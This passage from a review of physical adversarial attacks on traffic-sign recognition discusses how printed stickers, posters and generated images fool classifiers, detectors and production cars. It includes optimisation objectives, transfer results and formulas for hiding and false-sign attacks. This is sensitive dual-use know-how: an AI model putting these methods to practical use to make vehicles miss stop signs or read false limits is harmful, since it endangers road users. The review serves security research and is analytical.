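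| Poster with a faded arrow on a right-turn sign | LISA-CNN, "stop" | 11 of 15 | no test |

Some of the attacks succeeded only by a small margin. For example, with the abstract stickers at 5 feet and 45 degrees, LISA-CNN assigned a probability of 0.37 to "speed limit 45" and 0.31 to "stop". The graffiti stickers worked from all seven positions at 15 feet or more, but from only three of the eight nearer ones. A sticker can therefore work from far away but fail as the car gets closer, even though the algorithm averaged over photographs taken from different distances.

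The researchers also cropped every picture to the sign by hand, to match the pictures they had given the algorithm. When they cropped at random instead, keeping most of the sign in view, the abstract stickers produced the target label in 70% of cases on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. LISA-CNN still gave a wrong label in 90% of cases and GTSRB-CNN in 100%, so random cropping reduced the attacker's control over the label more than it improved the classifiers' accuracy.

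RP2 is a white-box attack, and Eykholt and colleagues left open whether it could be used on an unknown model. They argued that an attacker could closely copy a car's network by reverse engineering it, though Wang and colleagues knew of no effective general way to do so.

### The objection that cars move

In the same month that RP2 appeared, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) that altered signs posed little danger to a moving car. They said an altered sign might fool a network at one distance, but the car would photograph it at many. If the car's software took a majority vote over recent frames, a few errors would not matter.

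They altered 100 photographs of stop signs to fool the detector YOLO, using three existing attacks. For the fast gradient sign method, they set a large limit of 51 brightness steps. They printed the results on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which they considered equivalent to photographing a full-sized sign from a few metres. The table gives the share of printed signs that YOLO detected.

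| Version of the sign | At 0.5 m | At 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Fast gradient sign | 57% | 29% |
| Iterative gradient sign | 29% | 27% |
| Search by Szegedy and colleagues | 34% | 33% |

From 1.5 metres, YOLO found the altered signs about as often as the ordinary ones. This supports the objection, but the comparison rests on only about 30 signs because YOLO found so few at that distance. Other patterns worked better from farther away. When Lu and colleagues computed patterns on a sign classifier with the fast gradient sign method, YOLO found 47% of these signs from 0.5 metres and only 7% from 1.5 metres, compared with 67% and 30% for unaltered ones. They explained that the camera could still pick up these patterns from farther away because they were coarser. Each pattern seems to have a distance at which it works best.

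They also attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times with the YOLO detector running in the car. The patterns rarely caused the detector to make a mistake. In one case it labelled an altered sign "sports ball" in two frames and detected it correctly in the others.

Each of these attacks had computed its change for a single picture, so none of the patterns was designed to work from several distances. The attack on YOLO was also crude. It pushed all of the detector's outputs towards zero, including the box coordinates, and Lu and colleagues acknowledged that this wasted effort on irrelevant numbers. They ended by asking whether anyone could make a pattern that worked under most viewing conditions, which was the aim of RP2.

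### Classifiers and detectors

In their second paper, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the photographs and videos of the RP2 signs. Both detectors found every altered stop sign in the photographs. In the videos, they found the altered signs about as well as real ones, whether the signs carried posters or stickers. The researchers gave no detection rates and considered the effect too obvious to need statistics.

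They argued that the RP2 classifiers were a poor substitute for a detector. Cropping a picture closely to the sign and resizing it makes a distant sign look much like a near one, apart from the lost detail, and also removes much of the effect of a slanted view. Making stickers that fooled the classifiers from different distances and angles may therefore have been easier than it seemed.

A detector, by contrast, has to find the sign first and seldom places the box around it exactly. Researchers commonly accept a box if the area it shares with the true box is at least half the area the two cover together. A box of the right size that lies a third of its width too far to the left just meets this standard. The sticker then appears in a different place relative to the box, which can make a pattern designed for one position less effective. Lu and colleagues added that a detector can use the sign's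 surroundings, and that each YOLO prediction draws on at least 64 by 64 pixels, whereas the RP2 classifiers received 32 by 32.

These reasons are plausible, but the experiment could not confirm them. Eykholt and colleagues had computed their stickers on LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, so testing them on YOLO was also a transfer attack. The stickers might have failed because detectors are harder to fool, or because patterns often fail on any network other than the one they were made for. Somebody had to compute a pattern on a detector to separate the two explanations.

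Lu and colleagues said that nobody had yet done this, not that it was impossible. They thought a pattern that fooled a detector only occasionally was more likely to exist than one that fooled it reliably.

### A first printed attack on a detector

Two months later, three of the same researchers did it themselves. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, filmed 22 approaches to stop signs and took five frames from each. In each training frame, their program found the box that Faster R-CNN gave the highest "stop sign" score. It then changed the pattern on the sign in tiny steps to lower the average of these scores.

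The researchers digitally added three finished patterns to the films. Faster R-CNN had detected all the original signs, but it detected the altered ones in at most 10 of 110 frames. The printed versions were much less effective. The model detected two of them about as often as it detected an ordinary sign nearby. Only the third, which had the most extreme pattern, clearly reduced detection.

| Third pattern, Faster R-CNN | Altered sign detected | Ordinary sign detected |
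|---|---|---|
| In front of trees | 13 of 77 frames | 71 of 77 frames |
| In front of the sky | 65 of 132 frames | 80 of 128 frames |
| All frames | 78 of 209 | 151 of 205 |

The altered signs were 30 inches wide, and the ordinary ones were 20. Smaller signs are harder to detect, so the comparison probably understates the pattern's effect. However, the trees may have helped the attack, because the pattern contrasted poorly with them. The attack was weakest at close range, where the detector found the altered sign in 56 of 69 frames.

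Lu and colleagues could hide a sign from the detector in a single digital picture with changes too small to notice. They had to change the sign's appearance drastically to hide it across many views, and even more to hide a printed sign. A pattern confined to a small part of the sign only occasionally fooled the detector, even in digital tests.

### RP2 on YOLO

With a better algorithm, altering small areas was enough. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) adapted RP2 to YOLO v2, which divides a picture into 19 by 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each, or 1,805 in all. To suppress them all, the program finds the box with the highest "stop sign" probability, lowers that probability, and repeats the process with whichever box is then highest.

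The first patterns failed when the sign moved to another part of the picture. The researchers solved this by placing the sign at random positions and angles during the optimisation. They also minimised the total variation of the change instead of its size. Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of changes (0, 1, 0, 1) has a total variation of 3, and (0, 0, 1, 1) has a total variation of 1, although both have the same L2 size. A pattern with lower total variation is smoother, so a camera can make it out from farther away.

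They tested a poster that covered the whole sign and two rectangular stickers, one at the top and one at the bottom. Each video began 30 feet (9 metres) from the sign and ended when the sign left the picture. They then ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN to see whether patterns computed on YOLO would transfer. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector did not report a stop sign.

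| | YOLO v2, indoors | YOLO v2, outdoors | Faster R-CNN, indoors | Faster R-CNN, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% | 58.9% | 18.9% |

Each figure comes from 209 to 249 frames. The paper lists no results for an unaltered sign, so the detector may have missed an unaltered sign in some of these frames too. This matters most for Faster R-CNN, which reported only objects with at least 80% confidence in this test. Its 18.9% for stickers outdoors could include many misses that the stickers didn't cause.

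The stickers did especially poorly when part of the sign was outside the picture, perhaps because one of the two stickers was then missing, whereas some of a poster's pattern is always visible.

### ShapeShifter

The most complete reply to the objection came from Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, who attacked Faster R-CNN and borrowed directly from Carlini and Wagner. Their program searches for the values w that solve

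minimise E[ (1/m) · Σ L(rᵢ, t) ] + c · ‖tanh(w) − x‖₂²

The tanh substitution and the squared L2 distance come from the Carlini and Wagner attack, although the constant c now multiplies the distance. The mean E over random backgrounds, positions, sizes and rotations is EOT. The sum is specific to Faster R-CNN and runs over the m regions the detector proposes. L(rᵢ, t) is the loss for the target label in region rᵢ, so the pattern has to mislead the classifier in all the regions at once. Faster R-CNN also discards overlapping regions, a step that has no useful gradient, so the program runs this step normally and then treats the remaining regions as fixed while it computes the gradient.

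A small c allows the pattern to differ more from a real stop sign, which makes it more robust but also more conspicuous. To keep the sign readable, Chen and colleagues changed only the red area, not the white lettering. They made one pattern meant to be detected as a person, one meant to be detected as a sports ball, and one meant to produce any wrong result.

The researchers photographed the printed signs indoors from 15 positions, again 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. With the stronger patterns, the detector either missed the stop sign or ranked another label higher in 93% of the photographs for the pattern targeting "person", 93% for "sports ball" and 73% for the untargeted pattern. It gave the target label in 87% of the photographs for "person" but only 40% for "sports ball", where it often labelled the sign "cake" instead. Weaker versions, which looked more like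 an ordinary stop sign, caused an error of any kind in only 13%, 53% and 53% of the photographs, respectively.

For the drive-by tests, the researchers set up each stronger sign in a car park next to a real stop sign. They drove towards the pair at 5 to 15 miles per hour from about 200 feet (61 metres) away, with a phone filming through the windscreen.

| Pattern | Frames | Detected as a stop sign | Detected as something else | Not detected |
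|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 405 | 1 | 190 | 214 |
| Sports ball | 445 | 0 | 161 | 284 |
| Untargeted | 367 | 0 | 6 | 361 |

The detector found the real stop sign in every frame, so distance and light cannot explain the misses. Even a majority vote over the whole approach would have missed the altered sign. The attack was less reliable at making the detector report a chosen label. "Person" appeared in 47% of the frames when it was the target and "sports ball" in 36%, and in nearly all the other frames the detector found nothing at the sign. This limits an attacker who wants a car to read a particular speed limit, but not one who only wants it to miss a stop sign.

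The signs fooled other detectors much less often. Chen and colleagues ran the 15 indoor photographs of each strong pattern through seven more detectors trained on the same collection of images. Across all seven, the detectors reported no stop sign in 43% of cases for the "person" pattern, 29% for "sports ball" and 3% for the untargeted one. Results varied widely between detectors. One found a stop sign in only one of the 15 "person" photographs, and another found one in all 15.

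### What was left of the objection

The drive-by videos show that a printed pattern can still fool a model as the distance and angle change during an approach. They also show that a detector's search for boxes does not reliably protect it by itself. Lu and colleagues had called this an open question, and experiments settled it within a year.

The objection still holds for changes too small to notice. Every printed sign that fooled a detector in these studies was visibly altered, and the patterns closest to a normal stop sign were the least effective. Chen and colleagues thought that people would probably notice the changes to their signs but not be misled by them. The attack that works on the road is therefore closer to the adversarial patch than to the barely visible changes the Carlini and Wagner attack is known for.

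The attacks also transferred poorly between models. Stickers computed on a classifier did not fool YOLO or Faster R-CNN, stickers computed on YOLO had a small effect on Faster R-CNN outdoors, and the ShapeShifter signs failed on most other detectors. Poor transfer matters more for cars than the dispute over distance, because a roadside attacker rarely has access to the car's own network.

### Longer distances and false signs

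Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Seeing isn't Believing* that a car travelling at 60 kilometres per hour needs about 20 metres to brake on a dry road, whereas earlier printed attacks had worked at up to about 12 metres. They report attacks on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN that worked at distances from 1 to 25 metres and at angles of up to 60 degrees to either side.

For hiding attacks, they interfere with the detector's intermediate layers as well as its final answer. Their program compares the picture with and without the pattern at selected layers. At a layer with 256 filters, for instance, it averages the output of each filter over the area of the sign, which gives a list of 256 numbers for each picture. The sum of the squared differences between the two lists measures how much the pattern has disturbed the sign's features. The program minimises

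α · (box confidence) + β · (probability of "stop sign") + c / (difference in features)

where α, β and c are weights. The last term shrinks as the difference grows, so the program makes the altered sign look as unlike a stop sign as possible before the final layers process it. Zhao and colleagues credit this term with a 7% increase in distance and angle. They also trained the pattern on realistic backgrounds from internet searches, because detectors learn to expect a sign in certain surroundings.

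Their appearing attacks use two patterns, one inside the other, so that one can work at long distances and the other at short ones. Eykholt and colleagues had earlier tried a similar attack on YOLO, putting stickers on a wall and a cupboard to make it report stop signs. From within 10 feet, it did so in 25% to 79% of the frames, depending on the video. Sitawarin and colleagues (2018), in *DARTS*, made false signs out of logos and blank backgrounds. These need not look like damaged road signs, so passers-by have less reason to suspect them.

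Zhao and colleagues report a best success rate of 92.4%. Outdoors, their patterns succeeded in over 60% of cases on YOLOv3 and 78% on Faster R-CNN. They also tested transfer to three other detectors (SSD, R-FCN and Mask R-CNN) and report rates of up to 90% indoors and 72% outdoors. These transfer rates are far higher than ShapeShifter's, but they are for the best combination of pattern and detector, while the ShapeShifter percentages above are averages over seven detectors.

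### Patches around the edge

More recent designs are meant to make the pattern less obvious to drivers. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) put the pattern around the edge of the sign and leave the middle clear. They observe that most sign attacks cover the number or arrow, where drivers look. A patch may also have to stay in place for a long time before the target car passes, which gives people time to notice and remove it.

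Their method first uses Segment Anything, a general program for outlining objects, to find the sign's edge and turn it into a mask. A second network generates the pattern. Its training rewards both a wrong label and a close match to the sign in colour, texture and fine detail.

Ji and colleagues attacked four sign classifiers with full knowledge of each and also tested how well the patterns transferred between them. They report a success rate of up to 90%. They then photographed printed examples from various distances and angles and found that the attack still worked and still transferred to some extent. All their targets were classifiers, so the 2017 argument about boxes and cropping applies to this attack as much as to RP2. It is not yet known whether a pattern confined to the rim can also hide a sign from a detector.

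### How far the tests reach

The tests differ too much in design for a simple ranking. In the table below, an attack counts as a success in the two classifier tests if the model gives the target label, and in the detector tests if the model misses or mislabels the stop sign.

| Test | Network | On the sign | Camera | Amount of evidence | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues, RP2 | LISA-CNN, classifier | Stickers | Parked | 15 photographs | 100% |
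| Eykholt and colleagues, RP2 | GTSRB-CNN, classifier | Stickers | In a moving car | 2 videos | 87.5% |
| Lu and colleagues, third pattern | Faster R-CNN, detector | Whole poster | In a moving car | 209 frames | 63% (26% for an ordinary sign) |
| Eykholt and colleagues, outdoors | YOLO v2, detector | Whole poster | Moving | 215 frames | 72.5% |
| Eykholt and colleagues, outdoors | YOLO v2, detector | Stickers | Moving | 230 frames | 63.5% |
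| Eykholt and colleagues, outdoors | Faster R-CNN, by transfer | Stickers | Moving | 249 frames | 18.9% |
| Chen and colleagues, "person" | Faster R-CNN, detector | Whole poster | Parked | 15 photographs | 93% |
| Chen and colleagues, "person" | Faster R-CNN, detector | Whole poster | In a moving car | 1 video, 405 frames | 99.8% |

The frame counts make the evidence look larger than it is. Neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical, so 405 frames from one drive amount to one test of one sign on one day. Repeating the test with another camera or in different weather could give a different result. An average over frames is also a poor guide to whether the car would have stopped, since that depends on which frames the detector missed.

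Nearly all of these experiments used an American stop sign, which is large, flat and distinctively shaped. The only other real sign in the RP2 tests was a right-turn warning. In three of the four photographs where the attack on that sign missed its target label, the classifier labeled the sign as a different warning sign. Eykholt and colleagues suspect that small changes are enough to make a classifier confuse similar-looking signs. Conditions were also mostly good for the camera. Cars moved at 20 miles per hour or less in the experiments that reported a speed, and Zhao and colleagues worked on sunny and cloudy days. Eykholt and colleagues found that poor light, long distances and sharp angles blurred the details of their patterns and made the attack fail.

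*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that RP2 takes far more effort and expertise than putting a bag over a stop sign, covering it with a picture of another sign or knocking it over. However, people notice a missing sign and may report it, whereas Eykholt and colleagues designed their stickers to look like ordinary graffiti. The designs that worked best on detectors were posters covering the whole sign, which have less of this advantage.

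Eykholt and colleagues trained the classifiers they attacked with RP2. Most of the detectors were free to download and could recognise 80 kinds of everyday object. Chen and colleagues doubted that a real safety system would use such a detector, because a car does not need to recognise some of those objects, such as sports balls.

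## Road signs tested on production cars

Researchers who test a sign on a production car see only the symbol on the dashboard or, in some cars, a message on the internal data network, not the detector's boxes or scores. They therefore rely on transfer attacks and drive past the altered sign to see what the car displays.

### Tests on single cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* came from the automotive security unit of Harman International, whose researchers believed their test was the first of this kind. They computed the signs with a variant of the Carlini and Wagner attack that kept the margin between logits, with κ between 5 and 50, and used EOT with random changes of perspective, size and brightness. An extra term penalised any colour other than grey, so that the pattern could pass for wear or sun damage.

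The researchers expected fewer than 5% of such signs to fool a car whose software they knew nothing about, so to avoid printing hundreds of full-size signs, they first showed about 1,500 candidates on a television screen. A camera 7 to 15 metres away photographed the screen from various angles, and a second classifier labelled the photographs. About 100 candidates misled this classifier in more than 90% of the positions from which it could read the original sign. The researchers then chose by hand which signs to print.

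The researchers set up the printed signs around a closed track in Israel's Negev desert, mixed with ordinary ones, and drove a car past them for several laps at 30 to 70 kilometres per hour. About 40% of the altered signs fooled the car's traffic sign recognition (TSR) system, and those that worked did so on almost every lap. They counted a sign as a success if the car read the false limit or if the system unexpectedly froze for about a minute. They counted signs that the car ignored as failures, although these would be successes in an attack meant to hide signs. The 40% applies only to signs that had passed the screening, so a pattern chosen at random would probably do much worse.

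*Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes how researchers at the security company McAfee reproduced published attacks on sign classifiers and then computed stickers for a 35 mph sign. They tested the stickers on two Tesla cars built in 2016, which read signs with a camera from the supplier Mobileye, and the camera read the limit as 85 mph. The researchers then removed stickers to see when the effect would stop, but the camera still misread the sign when only a short piece of black tape was left.

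No algorithm had computed the tape pattern, so its success is weak evidence about optimised patterns. The optimisation may also have contributed little to the effect of the stickers, because in the examples that McAfee shows, its own classifier misread altered 35 mph signs as 45 mph, whereas the car read them as 85 mph.

The Register's *Researchers trick Tesla into massively breaking the speed limit* (2020) reports that the researchers tested one of the cars 125 times over four days with different stickers. They used the single piece of tape in 43 of these tests, and the camera read 85 mph in 25 of those (58%). After a misreading, the driver still had to switch on the cruise control, which then always adopted the false limit. In the demonstration, the driver braked at about 50 mph.

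MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* reports that Mobileye did not regard the test as an attack. A spokesperson suggested that even a person might read the altered sign as 85. The spokesperson added that the camera was not designed for autonomous driving, and that autonomous cars would also use crowdsourced maps and other technology. McAfee says that many people who saw the sign did not realise it had been altered. This is consistent with Mobileye's suggestion, because a person who read the sign as 85 wouldn't notice the alteration either. Neither company reports testing how drivers read the sign.

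Tesla acknowledged the findings but said it would not fix the problem in that generation of hardware. McAfee also tried the alteration on a 2020 car with a newer Mobileye camera. It did not appear to work, though the test was very limited. McAfee called its work "highly academic at this time".

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, computed optimised patterns on the detector YOLO v5 and tried two on an unnamed 2021 car model that reads 40 km/h signs. One pattern was meant to hide the sign and the other to cause any wrong reading. Both fooled the car, but Wang and colleagues, who checked with the researchers, say that Jia's team tried each attack only once. The results show that both attacks can work on that car, but not how often.

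### Thirty combinations on four cars

Wang and colleagues tested four borrowed or rented cars and repeated every run. The cars were models from 2023 and 2024, each from one of the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. To protect the manufacturers, they call the cars C1 to C4. C1 recognizes only stop signs, C3 and C4 recognize only speed limit signs, and C2 recognizes both.

Wang and colleagues chose three hiding attacks: RP2 and the attacks by Zhao and colleagues and by Jia and colleagues. In the original papers, printed patterns from all three had fooled models other than the ones they were made for. None of the teams had published its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks from the papers with advice from the original researchers. On the original research models, the rebuilt RP2 hid signs in 60.5% of cases, compared with 63.5% in the original paper. The rebuilt Zhao attack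 hid them in 84.5%, compared with 60.5% originally, and the rebuilt Jia attack in 98.7%, compared with 98.8%. Flaws in the rebuilt attacks are therefore unlikely to explain the results on the cars.

They computed each attack on two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and for two signs, a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. This produced 12 altered signs. They tested each car only on the signs it can read, which gave 30 combinations of sign, attack, surrogate and car.

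The tests took place on the roof of an otherwise empty car park on sunny afternoons. Each run began about 50 metres from the sign, and the car approached at 5 mph, the site's speed limit. The researchers counted an attack on a stop sign as successful if the car's display did not show the sign before the car passed it. For speed limit signs, they checked whether the display showed the limit as the car passed the sign, because C2, C3 and C4 display a new limit only at that point.

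The table gives the number of successful attacks in three runs.

| Attack | Surrogate | C1, stop | C2, stop | C2, 25 mph | C3, 25 mph | C4, 25 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | YOLO v5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RP2 | Faster R-CNN | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zhao and colleagues | YOLO v5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jia and colleagues | YOLO v5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
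| Jia and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All the cars recognised the unaltered signs in every run. Two of the 30 combinations, both on C2's stop-sign function, hid the sign in every run, and the other 28 never did. The attacks therefore succeeded in 6 of 90 runs, or 6.67%. In the original papers, the success rates for attacks transferred to another model were 18.9% for RP2, 46.1% for Zhao and colleagues and 89.8% for Jia and colleagues, a mean of 51.6%.

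The 51.6% and 6.67% figures measure different things, so the drop between them looks larger than it is. RP2's 18.9%, for instance, is the share of video frames in which a research model missed the sign. The 6.67% is a share of complete drives, and a pattern that hides a sign in half of the frames may still fail on every drive.

The original rates also predicted poorly which attacks would work. RP2 had the lowest rate but fooled C2 every time. The attack by Jia and colleagues had the highest rate and had already fooled a production car, but it failed on all four cars here. RP2 worked only when computed on Faster R-CNN as the surrogate, and the attack by Zhao and colleagues worked only when computed on YOLO v5.

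Three runs are too few to rule out an attack that works some of the time. An attack that succeeds on half of all drives would fail all three runs in one case out of eight, and one as reliable as McAfee's tape would in about one case out of 14. The 84 failures together are much stronger evidence that these attacks seldom work on the cars tested. Wang and colleagues note that repeated runs always gave the same result, and doubt that a few more would have changed anything. Testing one car already took over two hours, and with many more runs the light would have changed too much for a fair comparison.

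They also call their tests more rigorous than all earlier ones because, they say, those tried each attack only once. That is true of the two car tests they list, one by Jia and colleagues and a 2024 test on a Tesla, but their list leaves out McAfee's 43 runs with the tape and the repeated laps on the Negev track.

The low speed could have affected the results in either direction. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres. The camera captures five times as many images over that distance as it would at 25 mph, which makes the sign harder to hide. But the images are also sharper, which may preserve more of the pattern.

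Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the TSR systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too high because they counted every car sold by the brands concerned, which assumes that one model represents a whole brand. They also counted a fifth brand that they hadn't tested, which they had named alongside the other four to conceal which cars they tested. If the untested brand is the largest of the five, excluding it lowers the share to about 19%.

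Maps can't explain the failed attacks, because no map would include a temporary sign on the roof of a car park. Wang and colleagues found no mention of map data in the material they checked for 12 of the 13 brands with traffic sign recognition, including every brand they tested. Nissan and Tesla both have manuals that describe the use of maps, and at least one of them must be among the 12, so map support may vary by model or country.

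### How cars remember a sign

Wang and colleagues investigated why the attacks did so badly and discovered spatial memorisation. They parked each car, displayed an ordinary sign at the roadside for 1 or 3 seconds, and hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds. They then drove the car past the place where the sign had been.

C2, C3 and C4 displayed the speed limit as they passed that place. C2 also kept displaying the stop-sign symbol until it had passed. Both results occurred in all three runs of every test, even when the sign had been out of sight for a minute. C1 never retained the stop sign. Object tracking does not last a minute, so the other three cars must have stored the sign's position as well as its type.

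A hiding attack has to work during the whole approach, because a second of recognition can be enough for the car to store the sign. If a pattern hides a stop sign from 50 metres down to 25 metres and then stops working, the car still recognises the sign in time and displays it. In outdoor tests on YOLO v5, the attack by Jia and colleagues hid the stop sign in 74.5% of frames from 25 to 30 metres away, but in only 3.1% from 15 to 20 metres.

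The effect is the opposite for an appearing attack, because a false sign that the car detects only between 50 and 25 metres away stays in memory and still reaches the display.

In Wang and colleagues' stop-sign tests, the only car that any of the attacks fooled was C2, which has spatial memorisation, while C1, which lacks it, resisted all six attacks in all 18 runs. Wang and colleagues suggest that spatial memorisation may be a major reason for the low success rate, but these results are evidence against that, because memory should make signs harder to hide.

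To succeed on C2, a pattern had to hide the stop sign for about 22 seconds without a single recognition long enough to be stored in memory. C2's detector must therefore have been very vulnerable to those two patterns. The attacks on C1 failed for a reason other than memory, most likely poor transfer to a different detector. The scoring may also have contributed, because an attack seems to have counted as a failure if the car showed the stop sign at any time before passing it. A brief recognition could therefore have been enough to make an attack fail, even in a car that doesn't store the sign in memory.

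The speed limit tests can't settle the question either, because all three cars that read speed limits have the memory. All 18 combinations failed on these cars, which could be due to the memory or to patterns that never fooled the detectors. Researchers could separate the two explanations by repeating the memory test with altered signs instead of ordinary ones, showing them briefly to a parked car. If the car remembered an altered sign, its detector must have recognised it.

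Wang and colleagues can only speculate about why C2 was so vulnerable. Its manufacturer may have accepted more missed signs to avoid false alarms, or the car may use an older network because new designs take a long time to reach production. The researchers told the manufacturers of all four cars about the results.

### False signs from an image generator

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, November 2025) presents DiffSign, an appearing attack based on text-to-image (T2I) generation. The attack uses Stable Diffusion 2.1, which gradually turns random noise into a picture matching a written description. The description leaves out or replaces features that people use to recognise a sign. For example, it might describe the shape and colour of a stop sign, but with a painted ghost instead of the word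 "STOP".

DiffSign doesn't adjust the pixels of the finished picture directly. It uses gradients to change the noise from which the generator starts and one of the generator's text inputs, so the result still looks like a drawing. It minimises

L = Lₛ + λ · L_d

L_d measures how far a detector is from reporting the desired sign. For each of the boxes that best match the picture's position, the program subtracts the score for the desired sign from the detector's confidence threshold, replaces a negative result with zero, and squares the result. L_d is the mean of these squares. If the threshold is 0.5, a box with a score of 0.2 contributes 0.09, and a box with a score of 0.5 or more contributes nothing. Like Carlini and Wagner's f, L_d has no further effect on the picture once the attack has succeeded.

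Lₛ measures how badly the picture matches the altered part of the description, such as the ghost. It uses CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a text. The constant λ balances the two terms. In digital tests of the stop sign, the success rate fell to 0.9% without L_d. Without Lₛ it was still 88.6%, but the word "STOP" often reappeared in the pictures.

Ma and colleagues printed the pictures as posters 60 centimetres wide and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away, at different angles and in different light. They tested the footage on a research model rather than a car's detector, evidently the same YOLO v5 they had used to compute the pictures. The model detected the intended sign in 83.3% of frames on average. The false stop sign worked in 85.4% of frames in sunshine and 47.8% at night, while a false 5 km/h limit stayed above 96% in all conditions.

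DiffSign also transferred much better than an appearing attack that Zhao and colleagues had developed earlier. In digital tests on eight detectors, DiffSign succeeded in 82.7% of cases on average, and the older attack in 17.0%. The older attack succeeded in 98.6% of cases on the detector for which Zhao and colleagues had computed it, but in no more than 20.4% on any other. Ma and colleagues don't know why pictures from an image generator transfer so well.

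They then tested two production cars from leading brands on a sunny afternoon. They showed both cars a false 5 km/h limit and showed one of them a false warning of children crossing as well. The posters stood in front of the car or off to the side. The researchers drove past ten times in each arrangement while an observer in the back seat watched the displays. They moved the car away after every run to clear its memory. The cars displayed the false sign in 97% of runs.

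The paper does not give the speed of the cars, the distances or the total number of runs. Two signs in two positions would make 40 runs, and 39 successes would be 97.5%. If there were 30 runs, 29 successes would be 96.7%. Either way, the figure comes from a few dozen drives. Ma and colleagues also don't report testing the cars with an unoptimised picture of similar shapes and colours. Given McAfee's result with plain tape, such a comparison would help show how much the optimisation contributed.

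DiffSign pictures look less suspicious than earlier patterns, but many people would still find them odd. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought a DiffSign picture showed a real sign. 41% thought it was likely to appear in daily life, compared with 12% for the pattern by Zhao and colleagues.

Ma and colleagues used the simulator CARLA, rather than the production cars, to test whether a false stop sign would change how a car drives. The simulated self-driving car stopped unnecessarily in all ten runs with DiffSign and in none with the older attacks. The researchers attribute the difference to range. In outdoor tests with the detector YOLOv3, DiffSign worked from as far as 30 metres, while the pattern by Zhao and colleagues worked only from about 15 metres. That was too late to affect the simulated car's decision, although a late recognition can still be enough to put a symbol on a dashboard.

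### Hidden signs and false signs

The 6.67% and 97% results are compatible because Wang and colleagues tried to make cars miss real signs, while Ma and colleagues tried to make them see false ones. In a car with spatial memorisation, a single recognition can defeat a hiding attack but is enough for an appearing attack to succeed, so the car could resist most hiding attacks and still accept most false signs.

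Memory may not explain the whole difference, though. The patterns on the hidden signs came from older methods that transfer less well than DiffSign, and the two studies used different signs and probably different cars. Researchers would have to try both kinds of attack on the same car to measure how much memory contributes.

The track test in the Negev and McAfee's test instead aimed to make the car misread a real sign. Wang and colleagues did not test this, but they point out that the result would depend on how a car's memory handles conflicting readings. The pattern has to work from far away if the first reading stays in memory, or just before the car passes the sign if a later reading replaces it.

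| Test | Cars | Aim | On the sign or poster | Evidence | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* | 1 | Misread a speed limit | Optimised pattern | Several laps | About 40% of the selected signs |
| McAfee | 1 | Misread a speed limit | Plain tape | 43 runs | 58% |
| Jia and colleagues | 1 | Miss or misread a speed limit | Optimised pattern | 1 try for each attack | Both worked |
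| Wang and colleagues | 4 | Miss a stop sign or speed limit | Optimised pattern | 90 runs | 6.67% |
| Ma and colleagues | 2 | See a false sign | Optimised picture | 10 runs for each arrangement | 97% |

Ningfei Wang and Qi Alfred Chen worked on both 2025 studies, so the later one is not an independent check on the earlier one. An independent team would also find it difficult to repeat either study exactly, because both omit the names of the car models tested to protect the manufacturers.

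## From misread video frames to driving errors, by calculation and simulation

The share of misread frames is a poor measure of danger in a car that remembers every sign it has read. Suppose an attack fools the detector in the first half of the frames and in none after that. On every drive, a hiding attack would fail because the car would read the real sign in the later frames, while an appearing attack would succeed because the car would remember the false sign.

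### Two measures for a car with a memory

Wang and colleagues, whose tests had found this memory in three of four cars, proposed a measure for each kind of attack. They divided the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to recognise and store a sign. The attack succeeds in any one stretch with probability x.

A hiding attack has to succeed in all m stretches, so its probability of success is xᵐ. An appearing attack fails only if it fails in every stretch, so its probability of success is 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ. With x = 0.5 and m = 5, hiding works on 3.1% of drives and appearing on 96.9%. Even with x = 0.9, hiding works on only 59%.

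Real attacks don't have the same success rate at every distance. The general formulas therefore use n measured segments with rates f₁ to fₙ:

SysHA = (f₁ · f₂ · … · fₙ)^(d / nvt)

SysAA = 1 − [(1 − f₁) · (1 − f₂) · … · (1 − fₙ)]^(d / nvt)

SysHA is the measure for hiding attacks, and SysAA is the measure for appearing attacks. Here d is the distance at which the detector first finds an ordinary sign, v is the car's speed, and t is the time the car needs to store a sign. The car covers vt metres in that time, so the approach contains d/vt stretches of that length, and the exponent is the number of stretches in each segment. If d is 30 metres and there are six segments, each segment is 5 metres long. At 25 mph, a car that needs 0.45 seconds to store a sign covers about 5 metres in that time, so the exponent is 1.

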